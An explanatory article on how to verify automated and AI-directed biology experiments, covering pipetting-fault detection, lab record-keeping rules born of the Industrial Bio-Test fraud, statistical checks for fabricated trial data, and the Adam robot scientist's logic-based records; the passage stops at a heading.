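# Verifying automated biology experiments that no person observes

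## What becomes hidden when machines run a biology experiment

In an automated biology experiment, machines handle the samples: robots move liquids, incubators and microscopes run on a schedule, and software collects the results. Drug companies have tested compounds this way since the 1990s. More recently, software has also begun to choose the experiments. A laboratory is called autonomous when software chooses each experiment using earlier results and machines run it. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers, human or AI, use remotely through software. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes agents from autonomous laboratories because an agent can search the literature, write code and draft a report without handling a physical sample.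 But an agent connected to a cloud laboratory can take an experiment from question to written conclusion with nobody in the room.

Readers of a biology paper have long relied on someone at the bench who would probably have noticed if a plate had dried out or a label had come off. Without that person, scientists, regulators and the public need other reasons to believe that the experiment took place as described and that its result holds.

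### One experiment, link by link

A common experiment tests whether a compound slows the growth of cells. It is usually done in a microplate, a plastic tray about the size of a hand, with a grid of small wells that each serve as a separate test tube. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Basics of Assay Equipment and Instrumentation for High Throughput Screening*, a chapter in an online handbook for drug-screening laboratories, lists 96, 384 and 1,536 wells as the usual formats. A well on a 384-well plate holds less than 100 microlitres (µL), or about two drops.

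Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, ran this experiment at five research centres, with eight cancer drugs and one line of human breast cells. In their protocol a dispenser puts 750 cells in 60 µL of growth medium into each well, and the cells settle and grow for 24 hours. Another machine adds the drug at a range of doses. After 72 more hours, stains distinguish living cells from dead ones, a microscope photographs every well, and software counts the living. The result for each well is a growth-rate value:

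GR = 2^(log₂(x/x₀) ÷ log₂(c/x₀)) − 1

Here x₀ is the number of living cells when the drug goes in, x is the number in the treated well three days later, and c is the number in untreated wells at that time. A GR of 1 means the drug made no difference, 0 means growth stopped, and a negative value means cells died. The dose at which GR falls to 0.5, written GR50, measures the drug's potency.

All five centres received identical cells, drug stocks and written instructions, yet in the first round their GR50 values differed by up to 200-fold. People were present at every bench, so human presence does little to guarantee consistent results. Niepel and colleagues recommend automating every step, because pipetting by hand into 384 wells adds too much variation. Robots can also scatter the doses randomly over the plate, which stops uneven growth near the edges from biasing any one dose. These are good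 reasons to use machines, but a record then has to replace whatever a person would have noticed at each stage from the aim to the published claim.

| Link | What a person at the bench could notice | What record replaces this |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | That the question shifted after the data came in | Dated objective or prompt |
| Design | Doses too close together; no untreated wells | Plate map: which well gets what |
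| Protocol code | A step that would contaminate a control | The exact version of the code, with the results of automatic checks |
| Device commands | The wrong program running | Command log |
| Physical events | A clogged tip, a bubble, clumped cells | Sensor readings, images and video, if the laboratory has them |
| Measurements | A blurred image; untreated cells that look sick | Raw images and instrument settings |
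| Analysis | Software counting dead cells as living | Analysis code, its version and settings |
| Published claim | Failed runs that the paper leaves out | A list of all runs, and the provenance of each result |

Provenance, in the last row, means the recorded chain from a result back to the samples, actions, data and code that produced it.

At the level of code, the usual safeguard is schema validation, which automatically checks that a proposed experiment has the required form and stays within set limits. A protocol can pass this check and still be bad biology. For *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) collected eleven supposedly correct protocols for the Opentrons OT-2, a popular pipetting robot, from the maker's own tutorials and library. Two of them reused a pipette tip in a way that carries liquid from one sample into another. The team also wrote 22 rules that a biologist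 would apply when reading such code and had language models check protocols against them. The models caught all thirteen errors that the team had planted, with one to three false alarms each. Every planted error broke one of the written rules, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models catch mistakes that the rules don't cover.

Observations of physical events are harder to replace. Niepel and colleagues warn staff in their protocol that cells sink if plating takes more than a couple of minutes. They also recommend leaving plates on a bench for twenty minutes, away from draughts, because vibrating incubator shelves spread the cells unevenly. A robot can easily log the twenty-minute wait, but clumped cells will appear in the record only if somebody has installed a camera and written a check for them.

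During analysis, one centre's software counted dead cells as living, which made two drugs seem to kill fewer cells than they did. Anyone who looked at the processed images could see the mistake. But the counting routines are often part of the microscope maker's proprietary software, so another laboratory can correct the count only if it has the original images.

### The blocked tip

Suppose the protocol adds 5 µL of compound solution to each well. The command log, which records what the machines were told to do, contains a line for well H7 with a time, a volume of 5 µL and the word "completed". But dried residue had blocked the tip, so it never took up any liquid, even though the plunger travelled the right distance and the arm went to the right well. The log is accurate, since the robot received those commands and its motors carried them out, but H7 received no compound.

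Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that a well holds 1,000 living cells when the drug is added and an untreated well reaches 8,000. If the compound at this dose lowers GR to 0.5, the treated well should end with 3,375 cells. Well H7 ends with 8,000, so its GR is 1 and the compound looks inert. In an autonomous laboratory, the software uses that value to choose what to test next, so the error spreads to later experiments and a useful compound may be dropped.

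Such faults are ordinary. *Principles of computer-controlled linear motion applied to an open-source affordable liquid handler* describes an early pipetting robot that could miss wells because under 1 per cent of its tips came misshapen from the factory. The designers added sensors to detect these tips. If each well takes a fresh tip, a rate just below 1 per cent still means about three suspect wells per 384-well plate.

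*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions that software commanded, the laboratory realized, and instruments observed. For well H7, the software commanded 5 µL, the laboratory delivered nothing, and the instruments observed a healthy crop of cells. The laboratory system in *EnzymeRSI* (2026) similarly stores planned and actual values separately and treats a "success" message only as evidence of a software event. Learning what physically happened requires execution evidence, meaning measurements such as weights, images or control readings. Several kinds of execution evidence might expose the blocked tip, but each has limitations.

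Five microlitres of a watery solution weighs about 5 milligrams, so weighing the plate before and after a single transfer would reveal whether the liquid was missing. Weighing it only after the robot has filled all 384 wells is a much weaker check, because one missed transfer would reduce the total gain from 1,920 milligrams to 1,915. Evaporation or ordinary pipetting error could easily hide that difference.

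**Dye.** The trade magazine Lab Manager describes weighing and dye as the two common ways to check a pipetting robot. Dye has the advantage of working inside the plate itself. According to Hamilton, which makes such robots, a plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs, which gives the volume for each well and therefore each pipetting channel. If the laboratory runs the dye on a separate test plate, the reading shows that the channel worked during that test, but not how much liquid well H7 received today. Dye mixed into the compound solution would show this, provided that it neither harmed the cells nor interfered with the stains.

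Expensive pipetting robots record the air pressure in each channel during every transfer and compare it with the expected curve. A blocked tip makes the pressure deviate from that curve. Setty and colleagues put the price of these robots at $100,000 to $300,000. The OT-2, which they call the most widely used open-source pipetting robot in academic autonomous laboratories, has no pressure sensor. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) combined pressure sensing with imaging in *A Study on Micropipetting Detection Technology of Automatic Enzyme Immunoassay Analyzer*, using a pressure fault to trigger a photograph of the tip.

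Setty and colleagues pointed an ordinary webcam at an OT-2 pipetting robot and trained software to recognise normal pipetting. In recorded trials with a large pipette, it caught 23 of 36 deliberate failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. After dispensing, a tip that never filled looks the same as one that emptied properly, so the useful picture is the one taken earlier, as the tip moves to the well. In live runs with red dye, the system caught this fault three times out of five. A 5 µL transfer needs the small pipette, and with it the software caught only about three in ten failures. Many compound solutions are also as clear as water, and in live runs at its standard setting the system missed all five deliberately incomplete transfers of water.

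A **control well** holds a sample whose correct result the experimenter knows in advance, and it is run beside the experiment to show that the experiment worked. A plate like this one has some wells without any compound and others with a drug known to stop growth. UCSF's *Assay Development* guide expresses each compound's activity relative to those two references. If the blocked tip also served a well with the known drug, the cells there would keep growing and make the fault obvious. If the blockage affected H7 alone, every control would give its expected result. Niepel and colleagues place three copies of each condition on three different plates, so a single reading of 1 would stand out against two of 0.5. But if a channel stayed blocked across all three plates, all three copies would give the same wrong reading.

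Bultelle, Casas and Kitney (2024), in *Engineering biology and automation*, rank partial instrument failures as the hardest to detect. A half-blocked tip that delivers 3 µL gives the cells about 60 per cent of the intended dose, and the GR value shifts by an amount that could be mistaken for normal biological variation. The webcam detected all three transfers in which only a quarter of the liquid came out, but only one of the three in which three-quarters did.

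The sensible response is to combine several kinds of evidence. The VERID system, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), films the deck from above and the pipette from the side, and synchronizes both videos with instrument readings and a line-by-line log. It also continuously updates a software model of the deck, including the calculated volume in each well. For H7, that volume would include the missing 5 µL unless a sensor corrected it.

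A perfect transfer does not prove that the right liquid moved. *Labference* (2026) points out that a robot can successfully grasp the neighbouring tube and still violate the procedure. Weight, pressure and video would all look normal. The usual defence is to barcode the tubes and scan them at the moment of use.

### Three sources of opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person when that person doesn't know everything about the process that bears on whether to trust its result. He had in mind computer simulations, which run too many steps too quickly for anyone to follow. Opacity in this sense depends on the person, so the same experiment can be opaque to a customer and fairly clear to the technician who maintains the robots.

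Automated biology has three separate sources of opacity, which people who complain of a "black box" often confuse. One is a model whose reasoning nobody can read. A language model chooses the next experiment through arithmetic on billions of numbers, and the reason it then gives may not be what produced the choice.

An experiment can also be hidden because the facility is remote or proprietary. The customer of a cloud laboratory sees only what the operator's software exports and cannot inspect the plate in person. Bose's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* lists lost data, interrupted service and cyber-attacks among the worries. These concern the operator's systems and would remain even if a human scientist had designed every experiment.

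The last is volume. Setty and colleagues write that at scale "no human can audit every well". For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran about 36,000 reactions in one project, and a person who spent ten seconds checking each would need 100 hours. Volume is probably the easiest of the three to address, because an inspector can check a random sample, provided that the laboratory kept the evidence for every well.

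Each source needs its own remedy. A complete and honest account of why a model chose a compound would not reveal the blocked tip, and a camera on every pipette would not show whether the model had ignored a simpler explanation of the data.

### Four questions

Checking an automated experiment means establishing whether the laboratory carried out the stated procedure, whether the record is complete and unaltered, whether the result recurs, and whether the conclusion follows. A good answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to the rest. Xu and colleagues describe a version of this mistake in systems that learn from a single score. A botched experiment and a badly chosen one both lower the score, so a low score does not indicate whether the execution or the choice of experiment needs fixing.

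Execution evidence helps show whether the laboratory carried out the procedure, but not whether anyone deleted records. If a laboratory runs the growth experiment ten times and files impeccable evidence for only the two runs that worked, each surviving record is true but the set is misleading. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that nobody has changed the file since the code was computed. It cannot show that the file was accurate to begin with, or that no other files existed. King observes that nature, unlike people in business or politics, does not try to deceive the investigator, but it is unsafe to assume the same of everyone who handles the data afterwards.

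Repeatability means getting the same result again in the same laboratory with the same method, while reproducibility means getting it in another laboratory or by another team. Usage varies a good deal. Bultelle and colleagues set out the definitions of the US National Academies, which reserve "reproducibility" for rerunning an analysis on the same data and call agreement between studies with fresh data "replicability". Niepel and colleagues measured both repeatability and agreement between laboratories. Two years after the first round, a new technician at the lead centre repeated the experiment with fresh batches of nearly everything, and the typical error in GR50 was a factor of 1.17. Across the five centres, after a long hunt for the causes of disagreement, nine in ten GR50 values had errors within a factor of about 2.5, a large improvement on 200-fold but still clearly worse than one laboratory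 working alone. Niepel and colleagues estimate that this kind of care adds about 20 per cent to the cost of a large study.

A result can be repeated reliably even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. One of the five centres had replaced cell counting with a popular kit that measures ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. The two methods nearly agreed on the maximum effect of the drug neratinib. For palbociclib they differed by 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, because a drug can change the size or metabolism of cells and so change how much ATP each living cell contains. Even if a robot kept getting consistent readings from the kit, they would support a claim about ATP but leave the claim about cell growth unproven. The Assay Guidance Manual therefore recommends that laboratories validate a test for biological relevance as well as for steady performance.

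### Who needs to know, and what they can see

Scientists who want to build on a result need nearly everything in the table above: the plate map, the code, the raw images, the failed runs, and enough of the physical materials to try the experiment themselves. They often get less. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems, most of them purely computational, and found that 83 per cent had released code, while 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory that works with living cells has more to disclose than a computer program, so disclosure in biology may well be less complete than these figures suggest.

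Regulators have a narrower need, which is to reconstruct a particular study. To decide whether a drug is safe enough to test in people, they must be able to establish who or what did each step and whether anyone changed the data later. For regulated studies, they can inspect the site and demand original records, which journal reviewers can't do. Much early research, including most screening of compounds against cells, falls outside these regulations, so inspectors won't check its records.

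The public usually sees a press release, perhaps a paper, and sometimes a regulator's published decision. Most people would have little use for raw images, but they can reasonably want to know whether someone with no stake in the outcome had access to the full record, and whether another laboratory got the same result.

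## Contract laboratories that faked data, and the record-keeping rules that followed

Long before laboratories had robots, regulators were judging experiments they had not seen. A company that wants to sell a drug, pesticide or medical device often pays a contract laboratory to test its safety, and the agency that decides on approval relies on the laboratory's written report. In the United States that agency is usually the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Many of today's rules for laboratory records grew out of the discovery in 1976 that the country's largest contract laboratory had been inventing results.

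### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals on rats, mice and other animals. Schneider's *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine investigation that drew on grand jury testimony, reported that IBT ran 22,000 toxicology studies over about 25 years. By one estimate, it did 35 to 40 per cent of all such testing in the country. In a large room that staff called the Swamp, a faulty automatic watering system sprayed the cages with cold mist. Mortality there reached 80 per cent during one two-year study, and technicians threw away many of the bodies without examining them.

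IBT's rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that Syntex sold as Naprosyn, shows how an invented table can mislead an honest scientist. The contract called for 24 months of feeding, with regular blood and urine tests. IBT killed the animals at 22 months and did not tell Syntex. When the technician Philip Smith wrote the final report, he could find blood and urine results only up to month 15. He left the remaining tables blank and refused to sign. The finished report came back to him with the tables filled in and his name on the signature page. Later, the laboratory's pathologist saw damage in the rats' stomachs and attributed it to anaemia caused by the drug. He asked for the raw blood data, but nobody could find it, so he checked the values in the report instead. They seemed normal, and he withdrew his conclusion.

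In two mouse studies for the pesticide maker Chemagro, so many animals died that a manager ordered 1,000 replacements and told the technician not to record them. The plan also required a control group that ate a known carcinogen, to show that these mice could develop cancer, but too few of that group survived. According to Smith, IBT took the group's figures from another client's study, in which staff had painted a carcinogen on the animals' skin, and converted the skin dose into an equivalent dose in food. A suspicious Canadian regulator asked for the raw mortality lists. Smith testified that he then spent at least 60 per cent of his time for four or five months devising a numbering system to fit the false totals. Canadian officials and the EPA accepted the result.

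Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, uncovered the fraud after he pulled the naproxen study from the files during spot checks of recent reports. None of the rats had developed cancer, although ageing rats get tumours even without a drug. Assuming that one rat in ten normally develops a tumour during such a study, the chance of finding none in 100 rats is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Gross went to IBT to see the raw data and found rats listed as dead in one part of the study and alive in another.

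FDA officials described their findings at a US Senate hearing in March 1977, published as *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977). Original records of the naproxen study were missing, and IBT had not reported all the tumours it observed. In a second study, of an antibacterial ingredient in soap, Gross could not determine which animals had been used. The FDA also wanted a list of every IBT study on products it regulated, but IBT would not supply a complete one, and the agency had no legal power to demand it.

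The FDA rejected 618 of the 867 Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) studies it audited. The EPA found 801 IBT tests on 140 chemicals invalid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983). In October 1983, a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

An invalid study does not show whether a product is safe or harmful. FDA officials told the US Senate that they had no evidence that naproxen caused cancer. They objected to the drug because its application contained untrue statements, and it stayed on sale during the legal process while Syntex had the study repeated. Chemagro's two pesticides passed when its successor company repeated the mouse studies. But Schneider relates that a later National Cancer Institute study found that toxaphene, an insecticide IBT had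 declared harmless, caused liver cancer in rodents. When the EPA reviewed IBT's work, it therefore first checked whether the raw data supported the report, and only then whether the study was good enough to support a product's approval.

### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded with a code called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). It became law as Title 21, Part 58 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58) and took effect in June 1979, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history from RQA, an association of quality professionals. EPA (1983) announced matching standards for pesticides and toxic chemicals and named IBT as the reason. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own GLP principles and an agreement that members would accept safety data from one another's laboratories. As a result, a regulator in one country often relies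 on inspectors from another.

Most of the main requirements in Part 58 answer something that went wrong at IBT.

| What happened at IBT | What Part 58 requires |
|---|---|
| Studies ended early and the client did not know | A written study plan, approved in advance; the study director signs and dates every change and gives the reason |
| Managers completed a report that its writer had refused to sign | One named study director, who answers for the whole study and signs the report |
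| Nobody independent compared the report with the data | A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, that inspects the work and checks the final report against the raw data |
| Staff replaced dead animals in secret | Identification of animals in long studies, and signed, dated entries |
| IBT shredded raw data | An archive of raw data, documents and specimens, kept for a set period |
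| IBT would not list its studies | A master schedule of all studies, and access for FDA inspectors; the agency may disregard work from a laboratory that refuses |

"Raw data" here means the original observations, or exact copies, needed to reconstruct the study. The rules work mainly by making a false report hard to produce. A manager who wants to invent the weight of rat 112 in week 60 must also forge a signed entry for that day and make it agree with the feeding and mortality records. The forgery could still be exposed if the quality assurance unit visited the room that week. If the rat was already dead, its tissue should be in the archive with an earlier date on the label. Each record is easy enough to fake alone, but making them all agree is harder because different people hold them.

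Part 58 has weak points. The laboratory pays its own quality assurance unit, and FDA inspectors normally cannot demand the unit's findings, a limit meant to keep internal reviewers frank. Part 58 also excludes basic exploratory research and all trials in people. The rules did not end fraud. In 1991 the EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories in Texas over falsified pesticide data, and Craven became the first testing laboratory to face charges after the GLP rules took effect.

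An autonomous laboratory does not easily meet the requirement for a fixed plan, because its software chooses each experiment based on earlier results. One workable solution is to set the selection rule, the permitted range and the stopping point in advance, and to log every choice with the data behind it, but a person must still serve as study director.

### Records without paper

Part 58 assumed that people would write most entries in ink. In 1997 the FDA issued 21 CFR Part 11, which sets the conditions under which it accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. The laboratory must validate its software, which means testing that it works reliably and can reveal invalid or altered records. It must also limit access to authorised people and be able to give inspectors complete, readable copies of the records. Each electronic signature must belong to one person and show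 the signer's name, the time of signing and the signature's meaning, such as "review" or "approval". It must stay attached to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another.

Part 11 also requires an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or deleted each item of data. The software must generate this trail automatically, and a new value must not hide the old one. If somebody changes an absorbance of 0.412 to 0.512, an inspector should be able to see both numbers, the account that made the change and the time. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would not normally enforce several parts of the regulation on their own, including those on validation and audit trails. The older rules still apply, however, and Part 58 requires any change to an automated entry to preserve the original and give a reason.

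Inspectors often summarise what they expect of a record as ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. Two invented entries for an automated plate reader illustrate each requirement.

The compliant entry reads: "Plate 0412, well H7, absorbance 0.412 at 450 nm, 3 March 2026, 14:32:07 UTC. Reader PR-02, calibration check passed 08:05. Started by scheduling software, method 3.2; responsible person J. Ortiz. Second reading 0.398 at 14:51:20, reason: condensation on lid. Both raw files archived." The non-compliant entry reads: "H7 0.40 OK, 3/3, admin." An analyst typed that entry into a spreadsheet the next morning, after the second reading had overwritten the first.

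| Principle | What it demands | Compliant entry | Non-compliant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Shows who or what made the record | Names the reader, the software and a person | "Admin" is a login that several people share |
| Legible | Another person can read and understand it | Gives wavelength, full date and time zone | "OK" and "3/3" could mean several things |
| Contemporaneous | Made when the event happened | The reader stamps the time as it measures | Typed from memory or notes the next day |
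| Original | The first capture, or a verified copy, survives | Raw files remain | The spreadsheet is all there is |
| Accurate | Correct, with evidence that the instrument worked | Unrounded value and calibration check | Rounded value and no check |
| Complete | Includes repeats and failures | Both readings, with a reason | The second reading only |
| Consistent | Times and formats agree across records | Times run in order and match the robot's log | No time to compare with any log |
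| Enduring | Lasts as long as the rules require | Backed-up archive | One laptop |
| Available | Reviewers can find and open it | Searchable by plate number | The analyst has left with the password |

### Finding fabrication in the numbers

Someone who has never visited the laboratory can also detect fabrication from its data. The clearest examples come from bioequivalence trials, which test whether a generic drug reaches the blood in the same amount and at the same rate as the original. Typically a few dozen healthy volunteers take each version on separate occasions, and staff draw blood perhaps fifteen times after each dose. Measuring the drug in every sample gives a concentration curve for each volunteer on each version. For most drugs, the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the generic-to-original ratios of peak and total exposure must both lie between 80 and 125 per cent.

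A dishonest laboratory can get a drug through a trial by measuring the same blood twice under different labels. At Semler Research in Bangalore, FDA inspectors found in 2015 that staff had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples, and the agency rejected the company's studies the following year. In a trial like that, the instrument readings can be genuine even though the blood came from someone other than the volunteer on the label. But people absorb and clear drugs at different speeds, so if two volunteers' drug concentration curves nearly match at every time point, their samples should be investigated.

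A simple version of the test needs only logarithms. In this invented example the concentrations are in nanograms per millilitre:

| Hours after dose | Volunteer A | Volunteer B | Volunteer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 61 |
| 2 | 82 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 65 | 67 | 48 |
| 8 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| 12 | 15 | 15 | 19 |

1. For a pair of volunteers, divide one concentration by the other at each time and take the natural logarithm. For A and B the results are −0.05, 0.02, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.
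2. Calculate the standard deviation of those logarithms, s. It measures how far the two curves differ in shape. For A and B, s is 0.035, and for A and C it is 0.30.
3. Compare s with the noise of the instrument. If repeat measurements of one sample typically vary by 4 per cent, then measuring the same blood twice should give an s of about √2 × 0.04, or 0.057. A and B are at least as alike as two readings of one person's blood.
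4. Look at the average of the logarithms too. Had staff diluted A's blood by 30 per cent before relabelling it, every ratio would shift together. The average would move to about 0.36 while s stayed small, so dilution would not hide the copy.
5. Repeat this for every pair of different people. With 24 volunteers and two curves each, there are 1,104 such pairs.
6. Work out how many matches an honest trial would produce. Suppose that in trusted trials of similar drugs, one pair in 10,000 has an s below 0.06. A trial with 1,104 pairs should then contain 0.11 of them on average, so about one honest trial in ten would show at least one match by luck.

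A single match therefore proves little, and a mislabelled tube could also explain it. Several matches are far more serious, but an analyst cannot just multiply their odds together, because the pairs overlap. Four volunteers with the same curve, for example, make six matching pairs. A safer method is to estimate how often a whole genuine trial would produce a cluster of that size. Real trials have more time points than this example, which makes chance matches rarer. If the laboratory has kept leftover blood plasma, investigators can measure it again.

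In 2021 the FDA rejected all studies from two Indian contract firms, Panexcell and Synchron. Mondaq's *FDA Calls for Repeating Clinical and Bioanalytical Studies* quotes the FDA's letter, which held Panexcell responsible for the "creation of false data in the studies". In 2024 the FDA also rejected studies from Synapse Labs, in Pune. According to its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), an analysis of data from several applications found "significant unexplained anomalies" that pointed to falsification. The notice did not describe the anomalies, so outside readers could not judge how strong the evidence was.

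More is publicly known about another firm, Raptim Research, which measured how drugs pass through donated human skin. *FDA uncovers significant data integrity concerns*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, quotes the FDA's finding that skin-donor results were "nearly identical" between different studies. The FDA had inspected Raptim several times between 2019 and 2023 before it wrote to the firm in August 2024 about possible falsification.

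The agency generally rejects all studies from such a firm, because it can no longer tell which ones are sound. An affected generic is rated BX, meaning that there is too little evidence to treat it as interchangeable with the original. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating* estimates that the Panexcell and Synchron decision downgraded between 100 and 200 applications. The drugs remain approved, and in the Synapse case the FDA reported no sign of safety or quality problems. Confidentiality law restricts what the agency can say about which products relied on Synapse. Patients can look up a drug's rating, but many drugs are rated BX for unrelated reasons.

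### Copied tests of medical devices

Makers of medical devices also send much of their testing to outside laboratories. In one common test, the laboratory soaks the device in liquid, puts the liquid on living cells and measures how many survive, much like the drug experiment in the previous section. In February 2024 the FDA published *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, which told manufacturers to verify all third-party results independently. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese firms, Mid-Link Technology Testing and a laboratory known as SDWH, for breaching Part 58.

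Another letter to Mid-Link followed on 26 February 2025. *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* (Lenz, 2025) quotes it as citing cell-toxicity studies with identical data. Showing that exact duplicates are unlikely to arise by chance takes hardly any statistics. Suppose a plate reader reports absorbance to three decimal places and honest readings have a standard deviation of 0.03. Two independent readings with the same underlying average then match exactly about one time in 100, and six in a row match about one time in a trillion. Even a search through a million pairs of reports should not find six matches in a row by chance. A clerk might still have attached the wrong file, which is a reason to ask the laboratory before accusing it of fraud.

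In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would reject all study data from both firms until they had dealt with the problem. The list of firms has since grown. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) describes an FDA notice of 25 June 2026 that links to letters to three firms, in which the agency found that each laboratory had copied another study's results or created false or otherwise invalid data. The agency also reported that unreliable third-party data had left it unable to authorise some devices, so a manufacturer can be denied authorisation because of its laboratory's data even if it did nothing wrong itself.

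### What the rules and tests miss

An audit trail exposes changes made after data enter the system, but it can't show that the data were false when they entered. A technician who puts relabelled blood into an instrument gets a real reading, a correct time stamp and a trail with no suspicious edits. The blocked pipette tip in the previous section causes the same problem without any dishonesty. The plate reader could record well H7 in an entry that passes every row of the ALCOA+ table, even though the well never received its drug. Execution evidence might reveal the fault. An administrator who controls the server may also be able to alter the trail itself. Cryptographic records, covered in a later section, aim to fix this weakness.

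Inspections depend heavily on people willing to talk. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes an inspector who had made many routine visits to the Houston office of Cetero Research over a decade. He returned in May 2010 because a former employee had alleged that the company manipulated test data, and the next year the FDA announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless. The IBT prosecution also relied on technicians' accounts of what they had seen. A laboratory where machines do the work has fewer such witnesses, and better logs only partly make up for their absence.

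Statistical tests catch copying much more readily than careful simulation. A forger who understands drug trials could draw absorption and clearance rates for each invented volunteer from published ranges, calculate the curves and add 4 per cent noise. No two curves would match, so the pairwise test would find nothing. An analyst could still look for effects that the forger forgot, such as a small shift in all the samples measured on one instrument on the same day, or a plausible number of missed blood draws. Gross caught IBT this way, because the naproxen report left out the tumours that old rats normally get, though a more careful forger would have included some.

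Smith took months to make the false mouse records agree with one another. A short program could now produce a consistent set in minutes, but it cannot produce tissue or frozen blood. An inspector can therefore check for faked data by picking twenty frozen samples at random and asking the laboratory to remeasure them. This test works only while the material lasts. A plate of living cells may be useless within days, and Part 58 lets a laboratory discard fragile specimens once they have deteriorated too far to examine.

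## Adam and Eve: robot scientists that recorded every step in formal logic

Good Laboratory Practice requires a laboratory to keep its measurements and name the people responsible for them, but it allows the reasoning that leads from one experiment to the next to go unrecorded or be summarized in a few lines of prose. In 2004, the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues described a partly automated "robot scientist" whose software did some of this reasoning in formal logic. Its successor, Adam, ran whole cycles of experiments on baker's yeast and kept the reasoning and the measurements in one connected record. *The Automation of Science* reported Adam's results in 2009.

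### How Adam worked

Adam searched for the genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and cells build them from instructions in genes. Biochemists believed that certain reactions took place in yeast but did not know which genes encoded the enzymes responsible, which King's group called orphan enzymes.

The software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use up. The model is a network in which metabolites are the points and enzymes are the links between them. Removing an enzyme removes a link, and if no route then remains from the starting metabolites to the end products, the model predicts that growth will suffer. According to *Supporting Online Material*, the technical supplement to the 2009 paper, the purely logical method of the first robot scientist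 was too slow for a network of this size. Adam's software therefore combined the model with ordinary gene databases:

1. It listed the reactions that had no known gene and kept those whose loss should affect growth.
2. It looked up genes in other species that encode the same type of enzyme.
3. It searched the yeast genome for genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis of the form "gene X encodes enzyme Y".
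4. It took a yeast strain that lacked gene X and chose metabolites within two reactions of enzyme Y.
5. The robots grew that strain and normal yeast, each with and without one of those metabolites. They measured the cloudiness of every well at least once every half hour, for up to five days.
6. The software tested whether the metabolite changed the growth of the two strains differently.

The last step compares two differences because a strain with a missing gene may grow slowly for many reasons. If the gene encodes the enzyme, supplying a metabolite from that part of the network should affect the mutant differently from normal yeast. The expected effects were small, since geneticists had already found most of the deletions with obvious effects. Each 96-well plate therefore held 24 copies of each of the four combinations (mutant or normal yeast, with or without the metabolite), spread across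 the plate to guard against edge effects. The software then used random forests, a statistical method that pools many simple decision trees, to distinguish the two strains' responses. It repeated the analysis with shuffled labels to estimate how often chance would produce an equally good result.

### From a conclusion down to one well

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. King's group had already written EXPO, an ontology for experiments in general, and adapted it for Adam as LABORS. LABORS arranges the research as a tree of nested "research units", such as studies, trials and replicates. The widely quoted totals are correct but count different things. The tree has more than 10,000 research units in ten levels, and Adam's 6,657,024 cloudiness readings are attached to it. Those readings form 26,495 growth curves of about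 250 readings each.

One branch concerns a gene called YER152C, whose function nobody knew. In plain words it runs as follows:

- Yeast makes the amino acid lysine in a series of reactions. One of them needs an enzyme called 2-aminoadipate transaminase, and Adam's database listed no yeast gene for it.
- The database did list a rat gene for this enzyme, and YER152C was the closest match in yeast. The hypothesis was that YER152C encodes the enzyme.
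- If so, yeast without YER152C should respond differently from normal yeast when it receives lysine.
- The first cycle of the study contains a trial of lysine. The trial contains a test in which Adam added lysine, and the test contains replicate 1, which is a single well.
- Replicate 1 contains 51 readings from a preliminary growth stage and 298 from the experiment itself.
- Across the three metabolites that Adam tried, the software told the two strains' responses apart with an accuracy of up to 74 per cent. With shuffled labels it would do that well about 3 per cent of the time.
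- The recorded conclusion is that the hypothesis was confirmed.

A sceptic can trace this branch from the conclusion down to a particular reading, or from the reading back up. King's group put the files online as plain text, one for each gene, and *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* catalogues them. In the catalogue, the group discloses that in May 2010, a year after publication, it changed how the files describe relations between research units. The group deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers have to rely on its honesty, because nothing in the format would reveal an unannounced change.

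The tree also does not record some physical events. If a blocked tip had kept lysine out of replicate 1, all 349 readings would still appear on the correct branch, under a test labelled "addition of lysine". With 24 copies of each combination, one bad well would have a limited effect, and Adam's seven cameras and 20 environmental sensors might have caught a larger fault. The company that wrote the robots' control software kept the code closed, so outsiders could inspect the scientific reasoning but not the program that turned it into movements.

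### What people confirmed by hand

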